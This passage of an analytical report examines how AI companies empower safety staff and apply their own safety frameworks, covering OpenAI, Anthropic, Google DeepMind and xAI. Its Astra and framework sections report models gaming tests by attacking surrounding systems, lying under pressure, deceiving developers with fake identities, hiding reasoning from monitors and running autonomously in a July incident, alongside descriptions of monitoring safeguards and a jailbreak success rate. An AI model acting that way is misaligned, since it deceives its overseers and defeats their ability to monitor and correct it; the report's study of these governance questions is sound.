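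Conditions have changed since some of these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Before 2023, responsible-AI work often depended on volunteers who found a bias by accident or raised it in conversation. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular tests and oversight committees. In one, a researcher went back in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, who thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

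More than 120 of the 161 studies nevertheless reported that companies gave this work less priority than other AI development. Companies evidently added job titles and committees faster than they gave the people in them influence. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it. One study found that practitioners elsewhere ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then cited the ones they picked as proof that their model was fair.

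For some staff, good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. This gives them a reason to keep records that many companies lacked before 2022, but it also rewards proof of safety, and in the earlier model such rewards could crowd out protection.

The number of papers describing a problem doesn't show how many companies have it. Most of the studies rely on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and employees who feel ignored may be more eager to talk. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment. Deng and colleagues also have a stake in the subject, because all nine had published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft. The interviews are good evidence of how safety staff lose arguments, but they only weakly support claims about how much harm results.

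### Stronger risk officers at banks

The best numerical evidence comes from banking, where researchers can measure both the power of the safety function and the losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1995 and 2010.

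The index used public filings. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience. The index therefore measured rank and access to the board more than the size of the risk department.

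Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The link between risk officers' authority and banks' losses may exist because cautious banks appoint stronger risk officers. The researchers therefore also compared each bank with itself at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. This comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a new chief executive who both cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer. Still, the link is stronger evidence than anything available for technology companies.

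An AI company that copied the banks' arrangements might get less from them. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so a good risk officer protects the people the board represents. If an AI system harms strangers, the company may bear only a small part of the loss. Banks also have decades of records on failed loans, whereas an AI safety chief often has to argue about a danger that has never occurred. Once outsiders use the index to judge companies, a board could also raise the officer's pay and title without listening to the officer any more than before.

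### The computing power OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to give the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the next four years. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker* investigation, says the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

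The two percentages may be shares of different totals. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in mid-2023 and so promised the team 20. If it spread them evenly over four years, the team would get 5 in the first year. If OpenAI's total had meanwhile grown to 300, those 5 units would be about 1.7% of it. On this generous reading, OpenAI might have been on schedule.

Few people who heard "20%" in 2023 would have understood it that way. Lawfare, a law and policy website, quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute" in the months before he left. A promise that the company can spread over four years gives a team little to rely on when a product launch needs the same chips immediately. A fixed monthly allocation that only the board could reduce would have been harder to take away.

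Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Sutskever gave no such reason and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

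### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes another reorganisation two years later. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

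Safety researchers may well benefit from merging with the team that develops the models. They can work on a model while its developers are still changing it, and they don't have to ask another department for access. But when an experiment on a model's dangers competes with one on its abilities, the same manager has to choose between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis is a reason to keep safety and development work separate.

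The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe, also changed that month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, a few weeks after the models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that it had leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

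By both accounts, OpenAI had divided responsibility for at least some of these risks by subject. The accounts differ on whether a team still existed, but the name matters less than what its members could do. Constantin pointed out in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. That could be a serious loss if a model combined moderate risks in several areas, but Jain might be able to put that overview together. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, so the team's expertise probably remained in the company.

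David Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the kind of rigour found at nuclear plants. OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

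Robinson was well placed to see whether the reports came early enough to affect a launch. If the problem was pace, giving the same staff a formal veto might not help much, because they would still have to decide whether to use it a few days before release, with unfinished evidence.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

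OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job.

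Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defence in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the unprecedented investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them for a project with other AI companies, and had discussed the project with directors and senior executives. Wang, they said, had received access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

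These accounts are consistent with both sides being partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule in a way that frightens people who followed it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared comparable information for commercial reasons. Without it, the dismissals are poor evidence either way about whether OpenAI punishes employees for raising safety concerns.

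Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had previously encouraged staff to disagree openly and consult independent specialists, but that since the dismissals their former colleagues were afraid to speak. They asked the company to put in writing how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help even if the dismissals were justified, since a researcher who doesn't know what is allowed will probably do much less than the rules permit. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. If METR's access shrinks, outsiders will have more reason to share the group's suspicions.

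### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike joined them soon after he resigned. In 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, its "responsible scaling officer", to oversee its safety policy. Kaplan had the rank that Ellul and Yerramilli found valuable in banks. But he was also the chief science officer, so he was responsible both for advancing the research and for judging whether it was safe. Under the policy, employees could report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

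Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that people in the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name any decision that those pressures had changed. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work but said he was not its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

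At Google DeepMind, a council led by senior executives reviews projects against the company's AI principles. The company's team working on the safety of highly capable AI said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. This growth suggests that the company was willing to fund the research, but not that the researchers could hold back a model's release.

Google has a mixed record on dissent. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper did not meet its standards. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. As at OpenAI in 2026, outsiders couldn't separate the argument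 about safety or ethics from the one about confidentiality.

Former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Verge in February 2026 that its safety organisation was effectively dead. Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, and that a separate department without power would exist only to reassure outsiders. He had a point about powerless departments, which are a good example of safety theatre. But if safety is everyone's job, each engineer still has a launch to finish, and nobody's performance review depends on finding a problem that would stop it. Nearly half of xAI's founders had also left by February 2026, but founders leave companies for many reasons, so their departures alone are weak evidence about safety.

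### What departures can show

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of highly capable AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Fortune (2024) listed some of those who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

If each of 30 people independently had a 15% chance of leaving in a year, about four or five would leave on average, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be roughly 1 in 26,000. Ordinary turnover at that rate therefore explains the departures poorly. But the departures weren't independent, because people follow their friends and managers, and OpenAI had just dissolved a team that several of them belonged to. Rivals were also competing hard for anyone who could train large models. A fairer comparison would be with OpenAI's other researchers, and several of the company's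 most senior leaders outside safety also left that September.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the total.

| Who left OpenAI | When | Reason given | Was it about the influence of safety staff? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | The company's priorities and a shortage of computing power | Yes |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | To concentrate on alignment research at Anthropic | No, by his own account |
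| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | The company's advertising strategy | Only indirectly |
| David Robinson | 2026 | Too little care between launches | Yes |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed them over sensitive information | Disputed |

Schulman said that OpenAI had not denied him support for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Counting him as a protester would be wrong, even though his name appears on most lists of safety departures. Departing employees' statements are imperfect evidence, because someone who holds shares in the company or wants to work with former colleagues has a reason to be polite, while someone starting a campaign may have a reason to be harsh.

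The absence of resignations is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the safety team is powerful, that the pay is excellent, or that everyone who would have objected left years ago. Specific, checkable statements deserve the most weight, such as Leike's complaint about computing power, which OpenAI could answer by publishing the team's allocation.

### Do safety staff lend credibility more than they reduce risk?

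Some critics of AI companies argue that joining a safety team does more harm than good. In their view, the team has little power over releases, but its existence reassures regulators and attracts idealistic engineers who would otherwise avoid the company. The company can then build more powerful systems faster. If they are right, even sincere safety researchers contribute to safety theatre.

The argument could be right even about a team that does useful work. Suppose a company without a safety team would release ten systems a year, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm, for an expected 0.2 serious incidents a year. A safety team cuts the risk for each system to 1.5%, but the team's good reputation helps the company grow until it releases 14 systems a year. The expected number of incidents is then 0.21 a year, slightly more than without the team. The break-even point is about 13 releases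 a year.

The result changes if the extra releases replace a rival's. Suppose a competitor would have released those four systems with a 2% risk each. The two companies together would then expect 0.28 incidents a year without the safety team and 0.21 with it. The critics therefore need to show that credibility speeds up the whole industry, rather than only helping one company take business from another, and no one has measured whether it does.

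Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The technique made models better at following instructions and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, so OpenAI gained much more than a better reputation. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI, has argued that other people would probably have developed it soon anyway, and that making present models behave well was a necessary step towards solving harder problems.

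Defenders of safety teams argue that insiders see dangers early and can warn the public, and that engineers who eat lunch with a worried colleague may take the worry more seriously. They add that a team with little power today will be ready if the company's leaders change their minds. Critics answer that people can use the last reason to justify staying indefinitely, and that few insiders have risked their careers by speaking out.

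Events since 2024 have weakened that answer. Kokotajlo, Leike and Robinson all criticised OpenAI publicly, and Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI's researchers also raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra (see the next section). Staff who can delay a flagship product do more than improve the company's image, although a single delay doesn't show how often the company overrules them.

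The critics also assume that a company needs a safety team's credibility to grow. xAI is a rough test of this. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, while governments were investigating its chatbot for producing sexualised images of real people. A month later, former employees described its safety organisation as dead. A company without a backer as rich and famous as Musk might have found it harder to raise the money. But if investors will fund an AI company with such a poor safety reputation, removing the safety team from another one may slow it down very little, while leaving nobody to find the faults.

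## How AI companies apply their own safety rules

A safety researcher who wants to hold back a model has a stronger case if the company has promised in writing to do so. Most leading AI developers have published such promises in a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American developers promised governments to follow these frameworks. The companies write the frameworks themselves, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean.

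### From test to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" would significantly increase an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

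| Step | What happens | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | OpenAI describes what a dangerous model could do | Safety Advisory Group |
| Test | Staff run automated tests, with deeper studies if the results are unclear | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguard | Staff list the ways harm could happen and the evidence that protections work | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decision | OpenAI releases, changes or holds back the model | Chief executive or a delegate |
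| Review | The board can reverse the decision | Board's Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's top management appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group from among the company's leaders, for a year at a time. The group can make recommendations but cannot block decisions, and management may make them without its participation.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, shows how much judgement the process involves. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, which covered competition puzzles, finding flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network. OpenAI did not think this proved that the model was High, because the simulated network had no defenders and was tidier than a real one, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule that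 out.

OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards against misuse were adequate. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's restrictions. The jailbreak worked on 77.8% of requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times. OpenAI still concluded that the risk was "sufficiently minimized", mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find and an attacker would have to avoid its monitoring. That may be right, but the framework doesn't define how much risk is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify a required level of assurance.

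### OpenAI's "ambiguous" rule

The framework also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before the company uses a model that reaches High in hacking internally on a large scale. Misalignment means a model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. A model that can hack might be able to escape the company's own controls.

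OpenAI did not have these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal report the framework requires. In the system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the rule to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction.

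The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and thereby violating a new California law that requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said indirect tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

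The critics have the better argument about the wording, though OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The framework includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in the column that describes the danger, but the next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, has no such condition. OpenAI may still be telling the truth about what it meant.

The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of the model's hacking ability, found it completed none of the long attack scenarios and often lost track between stages. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test of long-range autonomy.

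The company therefore assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy despite being unable to measure it properly. The second assumption spared the company a requirement that it was not ready to meet. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework contained a much more precise rule. It allowed the company to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's research, reports that xAI published this version in August 2025, six months late. A week later it released Grok Code Fast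 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time.

xAI's reply was that the model was for programming, so the limit did not apply. Someone who uses a model only to write code may indeed care little about how it answers pressured questions on other subjects. But xAI introduced the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater when a model acts on a computer than when it only answers questions. If a programming agent tells its user that it has run the safety tests when it hasn't, the user may release dangerous software.

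xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher's article calls this an honesty rate, but xAI's model card gives it as dishonesty.) The model passed, though only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, a measured rate of 49% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 52%. A limit of 50% is also very generous, since it accepts a model that lies in almost half of the tests.

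### Google's updated Deep Think

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

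When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that people could therefore use it for seven days while the published evaluation covered only its predecessor.

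The inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the change, because Google's previous version of Deep Think had already reached 45.1%. Still, a rise from 45.1% to 84.6% is hard to describe as anything but a material increase in performance, whichever model produced it. If Google did the extra evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't check because it had not published the results.

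The week's delay in publication probably did little harm. A puzzle test does not measure whether a model can help make a weapon, and nobody has linked the update to an injury or an attack. But under the same interpretation, a company could delay publishing evaluations for much longer, as long as it kept describing its new models as modes of an old one.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic dropped the central rule of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the third version, in February 2026. The first version, in 2023, had committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities.

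Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was competition. It argued in the policy, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

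Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a second reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

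Suppose that declaring a model dangerous would cost a company $1 billion in delays, while wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe would cost it $5 billion. A company that considers only its own costs will declare the model dangerous if it thinks the chance of danger is above 20%. If the company grows and the same delay would cost it $3 billion, it will do so only if it thinks the chance is above 60%. Its written policy hasn't changed, but it now needs much stronger evidence to apply it.

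Removing the automatic pause reduces this pressure, so Anthropic's reports may become more candid. The change also makes the reports less consequential, because the company can now describe a serious danger without having to pause. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would have addressed Karnofsky's concern about biased judgement, but not Kaplan's concern about competitors.

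The argument about competitors has some force, because a careful developer that stops may lose its customers and influence to a careless one. But any developer that believes its rivals are worse can make the same argument, even a careless one. OpenAI's framework has a milder version, which allows the company to relax its protections if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other company. The announcement at least lets outsiders see when OpenAI uses the exception.

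Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, based on the argument about investors and computing power discussed earlier. Anthropic's change fits their prediction well. Its leaders can answer that they changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. In June 2026 the company also called for a global pause in AI development, so it seems to object only to stopping while others continue.

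Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher reports that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. An auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed the framework without learning whether it had kept the policy's more demanding promises.

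OpenAI similarly has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its document for California's law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words that the *Preparedness Framework* uses for Critical. But its sections on risk levels and safeguards do not repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s instruction to halt development at that level. OpenAI explains that the legal document covers the minimum that laws require, while the other also describes practices that go further. This division is reasonable, since a company that faced penalties for missing ambitious targets might stop setting them, but it probably makes the strictest promises the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

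### Astra, the first Critical model

A few weeks after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. If a model reaches the Critical level in hacking, the rule requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

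| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | It confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient |
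| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in Astra's development only for activities that fell short of the new controls. Whether this obeyed the rule depends on when OpenAI had "specified" its Critical standard. If the list of controls it published on 7 August counts as specifying it, work that met those controls could continue. But on 18 August the company was still defining and introducing requirements. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that update was still a plan.

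OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links one part of the pause, the two-week halt in training, to the July incident, and OpenAI might have ordered that halt without any framework. The runs it held back for longest were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did not necessarily delay the version it released in September.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between the company's training systems and the internet, and a new monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity with every piece of text the model produces. If the system detects a possible serious breach, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the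 work it covered.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more attempts to misuse it for hacking. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

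### Did the rule work?

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, thought the pause was a positive sign and could be a template for handling later concerns. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model* suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. OpenAI's actions are much better evidence of a working rule than a completed form would be, because while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, gave up computing power and delayed research.

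The sceptics think the rule should have applied earlier. In July, Calvin, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models involved in the incident seemed to have reached Critical already (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026). OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was carrying out a thorough review. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical left room for dispute, because it requires a model to be able to exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

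He also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. But the models in the July incident had reportedly operated by themselves for days. By September, OpenAI required Astra and similar models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, which was the kind of protection its critics had asked for in February.

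OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first announcement about the model. The pause was meant for adding safeguards, so a short one was not necessarily inadequate. But OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it had reorganised its Preparedness team only weeks earlier. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called the pause a legitimate effort and thought that more researchers would have left without it. He added that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour.

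OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the safeguards. Its monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers instructed it to, but OpenAI had seen little sign of this without such instructions.

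Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute published less reassuring results. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the tests were different, and the model often appeared to detect it was in a simulation. But they show how much a judgement that safeguards are sufficient can depend on who chooses the tests.

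OpenAI then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had scored badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the problem here was how it behaved, so the decision seems to have come from the company's wider judgement rather than a threshold. The decision also had commercial drawbacks. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

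Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it alone. In November OpenAI took a step towards sharing the judgement, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result, even if its chief executive still decides what to release.

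### Scoring the promises

These disputes may give a misleading picture because watchdogs look for failures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead scored 16 companies on the same detailed rubric, based on eight promises they had made to the US government on subjects such as outside testing and protecting their models from theft. Companies earned points for what they had publicly disclosed.

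OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, while the average was just over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, though the company may still protect its models. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but they could let an independent examiner confirm that the defences exist.

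*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by Stelling, Murray and colleagues in December 2025, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially by using measures that other developers had already adopted. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specific conditions for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

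The low scores are partly due to a demanding standard. An airline regulator can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so a precise figure for acceptable risk might seem more scientific than it is. The lack of rules on pausing is harder to excuse, because a company can decide in advance what result would make it stop even if it can't calculate the probability of disaster.

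The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also graded eight developers that month. Its panel of experts considered the companies' conduct as well as their documents. The best overall grade was C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It concluded that it was still uncertain how well these frameworks worked, and that outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed them.

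A score for a company's safety framework is good evidence of what the company has left out. If a framework has no rule on pausing, staff who want a pause cannot point to one. The score is much weaker evidence that the company applies the rules it has included, because it can raise its score by adding a paragraph and changing nothing else. A reader checking OpenAI's framework would have found the misalignment rule there throughout the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores also go out of date, as Anthropic's did when the company rewrote its policy two months after the December study.

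Comparing companies only by their broken promises has the opposite bias, because it tends to favour those that promised the least. The Midas Project could catch xAI breaking a promise because xAI's framework gave one number and its model card gave another. A company that had promised only to take honesty seriously could not have been accused in this way, however often its models gave dishonest answers.

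## Which laws and audits make firms act

Various laws can hold a company to its safety promises. Prosecutors can examine its compliance programme, shareholders can sue its directors, and employees can sometimes earn money by reporting false claims about security. Several governments now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks. How well these laws work depends largely on whether someone outside the company can compare the paperwork with what its staff do.

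### How prosecutors look for a paper programme

The US Justice Department considers a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company with a crime. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) gives prosecutors three main questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The 2024 edition tells them to find out whether the programme is a "paper program".

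Prosecutors look well beyond a company's compliance documents. They ask whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff were worried, and whether managers turned down those staff's requests for resources, and why. They also compare the technology the company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. Outsiders can rarely answer such questions, but prosecutors can demand emails and budgets. At Meta, those records would probably have revealed the revenue limit on the team fighting scam ads.

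Companies can read the prosecutors' questions and could keep a file of slightly modified deals to show an investigator. A bigger limitation is that prosecutors ask these questions only when they suspect a company of a crime, and a company that loses its customers' data to hackers is usually the victim.

Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes a March 2026 policy under which companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges entirely. This gives them a reason to look for problems, unlike the fines that discouraged electricity companies from looking. But the Department of Justice also promised not to impose an outside monitor on companies that report themselves and cooperate fully, so there may be no independent check on whether their compliance programmes improved.

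### Suing the directors

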